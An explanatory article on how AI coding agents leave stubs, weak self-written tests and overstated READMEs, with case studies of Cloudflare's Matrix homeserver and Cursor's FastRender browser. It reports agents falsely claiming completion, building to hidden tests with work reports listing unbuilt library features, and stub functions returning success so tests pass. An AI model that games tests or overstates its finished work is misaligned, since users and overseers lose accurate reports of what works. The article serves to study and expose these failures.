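# Missing features, stubs and overstated documentation in software projects written by AI coding agents

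## Coding agents, repository documentation and what counts as a finished feature

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands and decide when it has finished. This program, called the harness, gives the model its tools, instructions and limits. People use coding agents to repair existing software and, increasingly, to write whole projects. An agent writing a whole project produces a repository, which is a folder containing the project's code, tests, configuration and documentation, along with the history of its changes. The README is the repository's front-page document. It usually lists the software's features and installation commands, and visitors typically read it before looking at any code.

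When an agent writes both the README and the software, the two may not match. A listed feature may be missing or only a stub, or the install command may fail. At first glance, such a repository looks much like a complete one, with similar folders and test files and a README that presents the software as finished.

### How an agent builds a project

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. To fix failing tests, for example, the agent may run the test suite, read the errors, find, read and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again. The model uses the output of each command to choose the next step, and a long task can take dozens of steps. The agent works the same way on a new project, but starts from a plain-language request and a nearly empty folder.

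The model also decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary request ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Claude then "hands back something it believes works", and any further checking is left to the user. On a long job, part of the request may already have been lost, because the harness condenses the conversation when it outgrows the model's context window. Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may disappear in the process. A feature that the user mentioned only once, at the start, could easily be lost this way.

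At the end the agent writes a work report describing what it did and what now works. Often it has edited the documentation too. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined 33,097 pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) by coding agents and found that 41.5% changed documentation. In pull requests with several commits that changed both code and documentation, agents changed the code first 4.7 times as often as they changed the documentation first. That order is sensible if somebody then compares the two, but in 557 recorded coding sessions, Gao and Chen observed no agent explicitly checking code against documentation. Their records cover operations on files, so they could have missed a comparison that the model made silently.

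### A feature that passes its test and does nothing

Suppose someone asks an agent for a small invoicing program, and the finished README lists "Export to PDF" among its features. The repository contains this code:

```python
def export_pdf(invoice, path):
    # TODO: create the PDF
    return True

def test_export_pdf():
    assert export_pdf(sample_invoice, "out.pdf") is True
```

The first function is a stub, a placeholder without the code that does the work. It returns `True` to signal success but doesn't write a file. The test calls the function, receives `True` and passes. A work report that reads "PDF export implemented, all tests passing" would be wrong about the export, although the tests do pass.

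Stubs are an ordinary part of programming because they let the rest of a program run before a feature is ready. They are a problem only when somebody presents them as finished. If a function is supposed to write an invoice to `out.pdf`, a test that checks only whether the file exists would let an empty one through. A better test would delete any old `out.pdf`, call the function, open the new file and look for the invoice total.

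A real export function would probably rely on somebody else's PDF library. Such outside software is called a dependency. Tests often replace a dependency with a mock, a stand-in that gives prepared answers, so the real component need not run. (Testers also call those answers "stubs", but the word can also mean an unfinished function in the product.) Mocks have good uses. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment function that should retry when the bank's server times out. The mock bank times out once and then approves the charge. A faulty version of the function contacts the bank a third time after the approval but still returns "paid", so a test that checks only the result passes. A test that also counts the calls to the mock catches the fault.

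The prepared answers can be wrong, though. In the invoicing program, a mock that always returns "done" would let the test pass even if the real library rejected every invoice. Ning and colleagues set 165 tasks in which models had to supply missing mocks and the checks on them. Coding agents produced more runnable Java tests than plain language models did, but their mocks reproduced the intended behaviour no better. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that coding agents are more likely than other contributors to add mocks, and warns that the resulting tests may do less to validate real interactions.

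Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a patch to Django, a widely used Python web framework, that passed the official test without fixing the reported problem. Django's command to "flush" an output wrapper, which should push waiting text out at once, had no effect on the underlying stream. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, made every write flush the stream but left the explicit command ineffective. The test came from Django, not the agent, and was too weak to catch this. It writes some text, flushes, writes again, and then checks whether the mock stream has received a flush at any point. The writes had triggered one, so the test passed. The patch also broke a kind of output that had worked before.

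The build collects a project's dependencies and turns its source code into a program that can run. Continuous integration (CI) is a service that automatically repeats the build and the tests after each change and shows a green mark when they succeed. The PDF stub would get a green mark because CI runs whatever tests the repository contains. A hidden test decides whether the agent's work is accepted, and the agent cannot see it while working. A clean environment is a fresh machine or container holding only what the project's own instructions install.

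### Code and tests from the same model

In the invoicing program, the README, the function's return value, the test and the work report all indicate that PDF export works. One model produced all four, so a single mistake or shortcut is enough to explain why they match. The match would be decent evidence if four people had reached the same conclusion separately.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) tested whether language models catch fewer faults when they write tests straight after the faulty code. Five models wrote tests for their own faulty programs, either in the same conversation as the code or in a new one with only the task description. A fault counted as caught if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written after the code caught about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description caught about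 25%. Both rates are low partly because the researchers discarded the faults that were easiest to expose, so the gap between the rates is more informative than their size. Line coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, would not have revealed this gap, because both sets of tests averaged above 95% for every model.

Those five models were mostly small and, by the study's design, had got the program wrong. A stronger model may get the program right when the task is clear. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services from precise specifications, five times each, and all 15 programs passed the hidden tests. Sion and April then planted 46 faults in reference versions of the services and ran the model's own tests on them. Those tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average. Tests from a second session of the same model, which had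 not seen the first session's conversation or tests, detected 95.4%. In one service, the model correctly tied its protection against duplicate payments to the user but never tested this, so in every run its tests missed a planted fault that tied the protection to the login session instead.

The programs were correct, but their passing tests did not fully establish this. A fresh start helped more than a different vendor's model. A verifier built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 detected 85.1%, the same as the builder's own tests. This result comes from one pair of models on three small services, which is too little evidence to generalise about which company's model should check which.

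The presence of test files is even weaker evidence that a feature is finished. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied six models on the same 500 real software issues. The share of issues for which a model wrote new test files ranged from 2.4% for GPT-5.2 to 98.6% for MiniMax M2. But GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking, which wrote test files for almost all of them, solved 63.4%. In the tests from the five models that wrote enough to analyse, lines that print a value outnumbered lines that check a condition. Many of these files seem to be written to help the agent see what the program is doing during the work, so they are weak evidence afterwards that the code works.

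### Four gaps and the checks that expose them

A README and its software can differ in four ways, and each calls for a different check.

| Gap | In the invoicing program | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is absent | The README lists PDF export and no code for it exists | Look for each listed feature in the code, then try to use it |
| The feature is a stub | `export_pdf` returns `True` and writes nothing | Run the feature and inspect its effect, in this case the file |
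| The software works but the install instructions fail | Export works on the author's machine, but the install command leaves out the PDF library | Follow the README word for word in a clean environment |
| The documentation exceeds or contradicts the code | Export handles one page and the README says "any length", or the README gives an option that the program rejects | Compare the README with the code statement by statement, and run its examples |

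A README that lists an absent feature also claims more than the code does, but it is worth keeping this case separate from the last row because the repairs differ. An absent feature has to be written, whereas in the last row the software works but does less than the documentation claims, so editing a sentence may be enough. None of the checks can replace the others. Installing the software in a clean environment would not reveal the stub, which installs without error, and a hidden test of PDF export would pass on the author's machine even if installation failed for every new user.

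Checking the code for a feature takes some care, because code can be present but unused. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial agent configurations to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library, which other programs could call. The 222 hidden tests ran against a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In some runs the agents could run these tests without seeing their source, and in several of those runs they put the working behaviour directly into the demonstration page. One work report listed sorting, selection and resizing as implemented, but the agent had delivered only a 1,758-line demonstration file with no library in it.

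To find out whether library code did anything, Ma and colleagues replaced it with an instruction that does nothing and reran the tests. In one delivery, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the library's resizing code contributed nothing. In another, 12 of the 29 failed. The same check works on the invoicing program. If every test still passes after a feature's code is replaced this way, the tests never depended on that code.

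In the six runs without access to the hidden tests, by contrast, the agents delivered real libraries but missed between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours. They checked the libraries with their own unit tests, which test small pieces of code in isolation. One agent considered testing the table in a browser, as a user would, but decided that its unit tests were enough.

Several of these gaps can occur together. GrahamduesCN's *I Built a 'Production-Ready' AI Agent Framework. It Was a Lie* describes a pipeline of 14 agents that generated and published projects on GitHub in 65 seconds. One of its three repositories, the "production-ready" framework, held 183 lines of broken code. The second, a command-line toolkit, had a single source file, a template with a TODO comment where its core function should have been. The third had no source code, though its README listed login, payments and AI chat.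 The developer's own account of the failure and repair also serves as marketing, because it ends by advertising a paid template.

### Human-written projects as a baseline

People also leave features unfinished and documentation out of date. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, searched READMEs and wiki pages for names of functions, variables and other code elements that the project had since deleted. Their project lists date from June 2022, before coding agents were widely used. Among the most popular GitHub projects with references they could check, 28.9% had at least one outdated reference, and these references had been outdated for 4.7 years on average. The figure for Google's projects was only 5.4%, which Tan and colleagues suspect is because those projects are generally smaller and easier to keep current.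 Of the 800 popular projects whose full history they analysed, 82.3% had been out of date at some point.

Humans also write tests that still pass when a stub replaces the real code. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compares tests by three agents with human-written ones and measures the rate of "vacuous" tests, which apparently means tests of this kind. The rate was 13.6% for the human tests, 13.8% for Claude, 13.7% for Cursor and 7.9% for Codex. The difference between the agents' average and the human rate was within statistical error.

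The 28.9% is the share of projects with at least one outdated reference, so projects with longer documentation have more chances to be counted. Among individual references in the same popular projects, 3.9% were outdated. The method also flags some references wrongly. When Tan and colleagues reported suspected cases to 15 Google projects, four responded positively, four called the reports false alarms and seven had not answered. More important for agent-written projects, the method finds only statements that have become outdated, because it looks for names that were once in the code and have since been removed. It would miss an "Export to PDF" line for a feature that nobody ever coded.

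## Cloudflare's Matrix server: a README that called unfinished code production-grade

In January 2026, Matrix developers found that a chat server Cloudflare had presented on its blog was missing features it was described as having. Cloudflare runs network services for a large part of the web, and many programmers trust its technical posts.

On 27 January 2026 Cloudflare published *Building a serverless, post-quantum Matrix homeserver*, a post by employee Nick Kuntz. Matrix is an open standard for chat, and a homeserver stores a user's account and a copy of their conversations. Kuntz described porting a homeserver to Workers, a Cloudflare service that runs code without customers having to manage a server. He originally called the result "complete" and wrote that it was already running in production for the team.

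The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the project's public README initially described it as a "production-grade" homeserver. InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Matrix Homeserver Demo Sparks Debate over AI-Generated Code Claims* reported that the README also had a button for deploying a copy on Cloudflare. "Production-grade" has no exact definition, but programmers generally use it for software that is ready for real users and their data, and a chat server that can't keep uninvited people out of private rooms isn't ready for them.

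### How Matrix servers agree about a room

Every server with a user in a Matrix room keeps its own copy of the room and has to work out for itself who is a member and what the rules are. *State Resolution v2 for the Hopelessly Unmathematical*, an older guide on Matrix's website, explains how servers do this.

When a user posts a message or changes a setting, the user's server records this as an event, signs it and sends it to the other servers in the room. The signature shows which server the event came from and that nobody has altered it since, so a third server can pass it along, as the *Server-Server API* in the Matrix specification explains. The signature does not show that the sender was allowed to do what the event describes.

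Each user has a power level, a number that must meet a set minimum for actions such as banning someone. An event refers to the earlier events that show the sender was allowed to send it, such as the one that gave them their power level. Before accepting an event, a receiving server has to check it against the room's rules, which is called event authorisation. Every server must do this because there is no central server.

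Servers sometimes lose contact with each other while people on both sides keep using the room. In the guide's example, Alice gives power to Bob, Bob gives power to Charlie, and Charlie changes the level needed for a ban. A server that lost contact after the first step has a record of Bob's new power but not Charlie's, so Charlie's change looks unauthorised. Once the connection returns, all the servers have to end up with the same ban level.

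The procedure for this is called state resolution. Roughly, it works as follows:

1. The server starts from the settings on which both sides agree.
2. It collects the disputed events, along with any earlier events that one side is missing and needs in order to judge them. In the example, it fetches the event in which Bob gave power to Charlie.
3. It puts the disputed bans, kicks, joining rules and power changes in order. An event that grants a right always comes before an event that relies on it. If that leaves a tie, the sender with more power goes first, then the older event, then the one with the lower ID.
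4. It applies these events one at a time, and ignores any that fail the authorisation check at that point.
5. It does the same for ordinary changes, such as a new room topic, and finally restores the settings from step 1 in case something has overwritten them.

Charlie's change passes in step 4 because by then the server has applied the event that gave Charlie power. Steps 4 and 5 are mostly authorisation checks, so a server that cannot authorise events also cannot resolve conflicts properly.

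If servers disagree about the state of a room, the room can split, with each side holding a different view of who is in it and who may talk. *State Resolution* (Johnston, 2018) gives this as the reason to keep the servers' views consistent, and proposes a new version of the state resolution algorithm. Teams with years of Matrix experience still find security holes in state resolution. *Project Hydra* (2025) describes a fix that Matrix shared under embargo on 13 June 2025 with the maintainers of every known server that used the affected algorithm. The maintainers prepared a coordinated release for 11 August, and Matrix waited three more days before publishing the details so that administrators could upgrade.

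### A ban that the server should refuse

The following code is a simplified illustration, not an extract from Kuntz's project. It handles an event that arrives from another server:

```python
def receive(event):
    if signature_is_valid(event):
        # TODO: check authorisation
        save(event)
        show_to_users(event)
```

Suppose a room has members on three servers, called North, South and East. Alice, on North, runs the room and has power level 100. A ban requires level 50. Mallory, who has level 0, runs East and makes it send an event that bans Alice. The signature is valid because the event came from East.

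North compares Mallory's level of 0 with the required 50 and rejects the event. South runs the code above, so it saves the ban. South's users now see Alice as banned, while North's users still see her in charge. Mallory can then send an event raising her own level to 100, and South will accept that too.

End-to-end encryption would not fully protect South's users. In an encrypted room, the sender's device encrypts each message so that only the members' devices can read it, but the device gets the list of members from its server. If South lets a stranger join an invitation-only room, its users' devices may give the stranger the keys to new messages.

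Two people could log in, create a room and chat for a week without noticing any of this, because a missing permission check only shows when someone tries to do something forbidden. That makes it harder to spot than the stubbed PDF export in the invoicing program, which fails as soon as somebody looks for the file.

### The claims beside the code

Jade Ellis, who develops a Matrix homeserver, was among the first to object. She told The Stack that she had thought the project was a cool use case until she read the post and found overblown claims and some information that was "just wrong". In a public post of her own, quoted in the blog entry *Cloudflare Matrix Homeserver* (2026), she wrote that the code implemented none of the core parts that make Matrix secure and interoperable, and was "littered with" notes such as "TODO: Check authorisation", which programmers use to mark unfinished work.

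Matthew Hodgson, a co-founder of Matrix, responded on the Matrix website that the post had "severely overclaimed the scope of the project", and compared the server to a file system that ignores permissions. The table compares the main claims with what Ellis, Hodgson and InfoQ reported about the code published in January.

| Part | What Kuntz's post or README claimed | What reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
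| Event authorisation | The post listed it among the "core Matrix protocol logic" that Kuntz had ported | Hodgson: the code did not check permissions or uphold power levels. Ellis and InfoQ: TODO notes stood where authorisation checks belonged |
| State resolution | The post listed it as ported too | InfoQ: not implemented. Hodgson: the code did not model a room as a replicated graph of events, which the algorithm needs |
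| Encryption | The post claimed support for the "full" stack, including device keys, cross-signing and key backup | InfoQ: verification appeared incomplete |
| Federation (exchange of events between servers) | The original post called the homeserver "complete"; a later README claimed "complete server-to-server communication" | Hodgson: none of the core features needed to federate safely |

The evidence is strongest for authorisation, where two people who know the protocol well reached the same conclusion and the code's comments supported it. The evidence is weakest for encryption, where InfoQ reported only that verification appeared incomplete, without specifying which functions were missing.

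The post gives some support to Hodgson's point about the event graph. Kuntz printed the definition of the database table that stores events. It has columns for the room, sender, content and time, but none for the links from an event to the events that precede or justify it. Kuntz may have shortened the listing, or the links may have been in another of the project's tables. But those links make a room's history a graph, and the post never mentions them.

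Many of the post's accurate claims did not depend on the new code. Connections to the server use encryption designed to resist quantum computers because Cloudflare provides it for everything on Workers. The server cannot read messages in encrypted rooms because the users' apps encrypt them first, as they would with any homeserver. A reader who checked only these claims would have overestimated the project.

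### What the edits changed

Cloudflare revised the post at least twice about six hours after publication. At 11:15 a.m. Pacific time, it added a note that the project was a proof of concept, but the ending still said the team was using it for "real encrypted communications". By 11:45, the note also described it as a personal project. The post no longer said the team was using it, and Kuntz now wrote of having "been experimenting with the implementation".

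Those were real corrections, but as InfoQ pointed out, the update did not retract the specific technical claims. One sentence had originally said that the protocol logic, including event authorisation and state resolution, "translated directly" from the programming language Rust. After the criticism began, somebody changed it to say that Kuntz had ported the logic in another language, TypeScript. The revised sentence still listed event authorisation and state resolution, though reviewers could not find either function in the code.

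The edits also made the post contradict itself. The original named Tuwunel, a homeserver written in Rust, as the starting point throughout. Kuntz now says the port started from Synapse, the reference homeserver, which is written in Python, but the list of storage systems after the name is unchanged. Two later passages still describe porting Tuwunel, and one mentions moving its database queries across "with minimal changes". A port normally starts from one codebase, so at least one of these accounts is probably wrong.

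The revised post describes a TypeScript project, but its code samples for storing login codes and handing out encryption keys are in Rust. GitHub classifies a later copy of the repository as 100% TypeScript. The samples may have come from an earlier attempt, or the agent may have written them for the post, but the post doesn't include enough information to tell which.

The post is also inconsistent about state resolution. Early on, Kuntz credits Durable Objects, a Cloudflare storage service, with the strong consistency that state resolution requires. But near the end, Kuntz lists what the project uses Durable Objects for and leaves out state resolution. The list covers encryption keys, message queues for individual devices, and live room activity such as typing indicators and read receipts. Everything else "flows through D1", a database whose delayed updates had already forced the project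 to give up some of its built-in integrity checks.

In the README, "production-grade" also became "proof of concept", and Kuntz added that an AI model had helped with the code. But the blog entry *Cloudflare Matrix Homeserver* noted that the revised post did not clarify how AI was used.

Commenters on the forum Hacker News linked to another change in the repository, labelled as a clean-up of code comments. They said it deleted the TODO notes without adding the missing checks. If so, the change made the server no safer and removed the repository's most accurate record of what was unfinished.

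### When the developer cannot check the agent

Hodgson was more sympathetic than most. He wrote that someone who uses a language model to prototype an unfamiliar protocol "might not know where to check where the agent is overstating the truth".

This is a general problem with coding agents, and it gets worse as they take on more specialised software, because a person can only check a feature if they know what it should do. Anyone who has seen an invoice can check one exported as a PDF, but checking event authorisation requires knowing that a correctly signed event can still be forbidden. A developer who doesn't know this won't test for it, ask the agent about it, or notice when the agent leaves it out of a work report. Before coding agents, a developer who knew so little about Matrix would probably have got stuck long before having a server to announce, but the agent let the developer get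 that far without learning the protocol.

Asking an agent to check its own work only partly solves the problem, because an agent that missed the requirement for a room to have an event graph is unlikely to write a test for one.

Kuntz later said the project was meant to show that people could exchange encrypted messages through Workers using Element, a popular Matrix app. That helps explain the mistake, because a newcomer can check this by opening the app and sending a message, and it may well have worked. The problem was the claims about permissions, conflicts between servers and fitness for production, which went far beyond the demonstration.

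It isn't clear who first made those claims. Ellis wrote that AI had generated both the post and the README, but Kuntz has credited Claude Code only with help on the implementation. The coding sessions don't seem to be public. The agent may have reported the features as finished, or it may have reported the gaps and Kuntz overlooked them. Hodgson's explanation fits the first possibility better.

Lack of expertise also explains only part of what went wrong. Someone who didn't understand Matrix could still have searched the project for "TODO" and found "Check authorisation", which is worrying in a server that handles private messages. Any careful reader of the post could have seen its contradictions about Synapse, Tuwunel and Rust. But no reviewer reported a comment marking the missing event graph, and finding that gap took someone who knew what a Matrix server should contain. Cloudflare could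 have asked such a person before publishing.

Another remedy, which requires no expertise, is to be precise about what you built, as one commenter quoted by InfoQ recommended. Kuntz could have written that two people had exchanged encrypted messages through the server and that nobody had tested it with hostile users or other servers. That would have accurately described what was still an interesting prototype.

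Hodgson thought the prototype had value because it showed how Workers operates and its code could become the basis of a working server. He also objected to the pile-on against Kuntz, though he considered some of the criticism justified. People were probably angrier because a similar dispute had occurred only days earlier over FastRender, a browser that Cursor's agents had written. Some commenters called for Kuntz to be fired, which seems out of proportion to an inaccurate blog post, particularly one that a company had chosen to publish.

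Hodgson had reasons not to offend Cloudflare. The company already protects the Matrix website's traffic, and his response ended with an appeal for companies like Cloudflare to become paying members of the Matrix Foundation. This makes his praise a little less informative and his technical criticism more informative.

### The later README

It is uncertain whether the project ever gained the missing parts. A copy of the repository from May 2026, under another GitHub account, has a README titled *Matrix Homeserver on Cloudflare Workers*. This README is much more candid than the January version about the project's readiness and the use of AI. It calls the project an example prototype that is not endorsed as ready for production, and acknowledges assistance from Claude Code with the Opus 4.5 model.

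The feature list underneath is as ambitious as before, and includes event authorisation, state resolution and "full support for room versions 1-12". A room version is the set of rules a room follows. Version 1 resolves conflicts differently from later versions, so full support would require more than one resolution algorithm. Another heading refers to endpoints added for "full" compliance with version 1.17 of the Matrix specification.

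Some of this may be true. The README names the source file that supposedly contains event authorisation and state resolution, and an agent could have written both in the intervening months. But there seems to be no independent review of the later code, and a feature list is poor evidence when the project's earlier claims about the same features were wrong. For events arriving from other servers, the security section lists signature verification but doesn't mention power levels, and Mallory's ban would pass a signature check.

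The README offers a live server and a link to the Matrix Federation Tester for verifying compatibility. That tool mainly checks whether other servers can find the homeserver, connect to it securely and obtain its signing keys. It does not test whether the homeserver enforces a room's rules.

Two experiments would be much more informative. In the first, a tester would send a correctly signed ban from a user with power level 0 and check whether the server rejects it. In the second, the tester would disconnect the server from a Synapse server, repeat the changes by Alice, Bob and Charlie, reconnect the servers and compare the ban levels on each. The tester would need some knowledge of Matrix to design these experiments, but not to understand the results.

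## Cursor's FastRender browser: published before it had build instructions

On 14 January 2026 Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in coding agents, announced a web browser called FastRender and linked to its source code. AI agents had written the browser. Two days later an outside programmer reported that the code did not compile. Anyone with a Rust compiler could check this, whereas it took Matrix experts to find what was missing from Cloudflare's server. By 19 January the code compiled, and the browser could show Google's homepage with a few visible faults.

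A browser's engine is the code that turns a page's HTML (its content) and CSS (its styling) into a picture on the screen. A browser also has to run JavaScript, the language of the programs inside web pages. The agents wrote FastRender in Rust, so a compiler has to translate the source code before anyone can run the browser, and this fails if the compiler finds even one error.

### A week of agents working in parallel

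Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, described the experiment in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* on Cursor's blog. Lin first gave all the agents equal status and had them claim tasks in a shared file. Each agent had to lock the file before changing it, and some left it locked afterwards, so twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. The agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

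Lin then gave the agents different roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers each completed a task and submitted the result, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Agents organised this way worked on the browser for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files.

The programmer Simon Willison interviewed Lin about the project. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, about 300 per machine, and that the project had nearly 30,000 commits (recorded changes to the repository). The agents could consult copies of the official web standards, and early on they compared screenshots of their pages with reference images. Once a run had started, Lin could stop it but not redirect it.

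Lin tried a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 before using thousands of agents. In a follow-up post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin writes that the agent "frequently stopped to proclaim success despite being far from it". Lin also found from watching the system run that a prohibition such as "No TODOs, no partial implementations" worked better than a reminder to finish, but gives no measurements for this.

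### What Cursor claimed

In the January post, Lin described the goal as "building a web browser from scratch" and concluded that hundreds of agents could work together for weeks, "making real progress on ambitious projects". Lin did not say that the browser was finished or that readers could run it. The post linked to the source code but did not include a build command, a version known to work or a list of what was missing.

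Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, was bolder on social media. He wrote, "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor", according to Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. Truell said the browser had three million lines of code and listed "a custom JS VM", a component for running JavaScript, among its parts, but added that it "kind of works". *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the announcement was viewed over six million times, so it probably shaped what people believed Cursor had built more than Lin's careful wording did.

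### The check of 16 January

A programmer who blogs as embedding-shapes tried to compile the published code and got 34 errors and 94 warnings. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that recent CI runs were failing, some because of mistakes in the CI configuration, and that the project had accepted recent pull requests anyway. The programmer also went through the latest 100 commits and could not find one that compiled cleanly.

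The critic, embedding-shapes, acknowledged that Cursor had never explicitly claimed the browser worked, but argued that the post gave that impression. embedding-shapes proposed that a browser experiment should at least compile and display a trivial HTML file. The published code did not meet that standard.

Some of the criticism went further than the evidence. embedding-shapes wrote that, seemingly, the browser had never been able to build and the agents had never run the compiler. But 100 commits are a small part of this project's history. At the peak rate in Lin's follow-up post, about 1,000 commits an hour, they take six minutes. The agents also needed a running program to produce the screenshots they compared, and Lin reports that hundreds of agents compiling at the same time made the disk a bottleneck.

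### Why the shared code stayed broken

Each worker had its own copy of the code. Suppose one worker renames a function from `draw_text` to `paint_text` and updates every line that uses it. Another worker, whose copy predates the change, writes a new feature that calls `draw_text`. Both copies compile, and Git, which combines their changes, reports no conflict because the workers changed different files. But the combined code doesn't compile, because `draw_text` no longer exists.

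Lin wrote in the January post that workers were submitting code "with minimal conflicts". Even if that was accurate, it didn't show that the browser worked.

The usual remedy is to test each change against the latest shared code before accepting it. When Lin required every commit to be fully correct, a single typo could halt the whole system. Agents abandoned their own tasks to fix it, and many got in each other's way. Lin also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and combined everyone's work, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Lin dropped both ideas and let agents submit code with small errors, expecting other agents to fix them soon.

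When Willison asked about this, Lin said the errors weren't accumulating: "It's a stable rate of errors." That may well be true, but if agents introduce errors about as fast as they fix them, the shared code will nearly always contain a few, and it will nearly always fail to compile for anyone who downloads it.

Lin, replying to critics on Hacker News as wilsonzlin, wrote that the harness "can occasionally leave the repo in an incomplete state". The follow-up post later described the code as "perhaps rarely completely clean", which fits the 100 failed commits better.

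Lin does not seem to have published a count of errors over time, which would show whether the rate was stable. But a later run gives Lin some support, because agents split the browser's code into many separate packages, left it badly broken, and then got it working again within a few days.

The same kind of system became unstable in another Cursor experiment. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes a test in which an old and a new version of the harness tried to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from its documentation. With the model Grok 4.5, the old harness produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, and the rate was still rising when Cursor paused the run. This suggests that the design alone did not guarantee stability, although merge conflicts are different from compiler errors and the browser run used other models.

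Lin proposes a "green" branch, a separate version of the code that an agent regularly repairs until it is ready for release. This would let the workers keep their speed and give everyone else code that builds. Cursor could have published such a version instead.

### The JavaScript engine was switched off

During the interview, Lin loaded FastRender's GitHub page, Wikipedia and CNN. All three were slow to appear but usable. JavaScript was off. The agents were still writing its engine and had decided to put it behind a feature flag, a switch in the code that turns a feature on or off.

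This is a normal way to handle unfinished work, and better than the stubbed PDF export in the invoicing program. But it makes the source code a poor guide to what the browser can do. Someone who looked in the repository for the JavaScript engine Truell had announced would find it, but would have to notice the switch or run the browser to learn that pages couldn't use it.

The README that followed the criticism is more careful. In a copy of wilsonzlin's *FastRender*, it calls the browser experimental and under development, and lists JavaScript under "Goals". That list also includes HTML and CSS rendering, which already partly worked, so it doesn't show which goals the agents had reached.

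### How much the agents wrote from scratch

FastRender's dependencies included parts of Servo, an open-source browser engine, and QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. Some commenters concluded from the dependency list that the agents had just combined existing software. Another commenter in the thread with wilsonzlin replied that FastRender used Servo's code only for splitting HTML into its basic pieces, matching CSS rules to parts of the page, and some low-level structures. A library called Taffy handled flexbox and grid, two common page layout methods.

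According to Lin, an agent needed a JavaScript engine before the other agents had finished theirs, so it used QuickJS to keep working and planned to replace it later. Willison compared this to an engineer who gets tired of waiting for another team. The agents had also copied Taffy into the project early and kept modifying it.

Lin had told the agents to build a browser from scratch without specifying which libraries they could use, and later called this an "oversight in instructions". Lin said a later run with a list of forbidden libraries corrected the problem.

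On Hacker News, Lin suggested a reasonable definition of "from scratch" that allows libraries other major browsers also use, such as HarfBuzz, which selects and positions the characters in a line of text. But Lin also agreed that the agents could have written some of the borrowed parts themselves, and had begun removing many of them. "From scratch" was therefore an overstatement in January, though "glued together" was also unfair because the agents had written much of the engine, including the code for laying out text and tables, applying styles and drawing the page.

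### What the later build settled

After the complaints, Lin added a newer version of the code that fixed the build, and the README gained build instructions. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them on a Mac on 19 January and got a working browser window. Google's homepage looked mostly correct, but its buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus icon floated near one of them. On Willison's own blog, a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. The name on the browser's tab was garbled.

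That answered the two most basic complaints, since outsiders could now build FastRender and it displayed far more than a trivial HTML file. It also weakened the claim that FastRender was a wrapper around another engine. Willison pointed out that FastRender's faults were evidence against this claim, presumably because a mature engine would not have them.

It is less clear whether the agents repaired the build on their own. Lin presented the new version as the system's progress, but commenters asked what Lin had done after people failed to compile the project, and who had made certain commits. Some suspected that a person had patched the code. The question matters because the experiment's main claim was that agents could do the work without human help.

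The new build also did not answer criticism of the browser's design. Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer who posts on Hacker News as polyglotfacto, accepted that the agents had done more than connect libraries, but called the approach "simply not scalable to a working browser ever". His example was the code that decides when to redraw the screen. A browser runs a page's JavaScript as a series of tasks, and after each task it must run any small follow-up jobs waiting in a queue. Under the web standard, redrawing is one of these tasks, so the follow-up jobs must run after it too. But the agents' notes described redrawing as happening outside this cycle.

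Willison's screenshots could not have revealed such a mistake, because it concerns the order in which a page's JavaScript runs, and JavaScript was off. Lin has since admitted that the first simple version of the browser had an architecture "unfit to evolve into a full browser", and blamed the initial instructions. Terzian may have examined a different version, but the admission makes his general concern more credible.

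Lin's main defence was that Cursor built the browser to test the harness and never meant people to use it. Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, told Goldman much the same, saying he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". This is a good answer to anyone who expected a rival to Chrome, but a weaker one to embedding-shapes, because a test of a harness should produce a result, and the obvious one to report is whether the software runs. By July Lin was describing the browser as a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software", and there would have been much less to argue about if Cursor had written that in January.

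### A million lines of code

In the first post, Lin put FastRender at over a million lines of code. Truell put it at three million, and Willison later put it at about 1.6 million. The figures may come from different dates or include different files. None of them measures how much of a browser the agents had built.

embedding-shapes soon provided a comparison by building a browser with a single agent. As Willison (2026) describes in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, this took three days and 20,000 lines of Rust. The browser used no outside Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. Willison tried it on the same blog and found everything in the right place except for one missing image.

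Willison had been excited about FastRender partly because it seemed to need thousands of agents. After the smaller browser appeared, he told Hacker News commenter Imustaskforhelp that he was still waiting for "concrete evidence" that swarms of agents are worthwhile.

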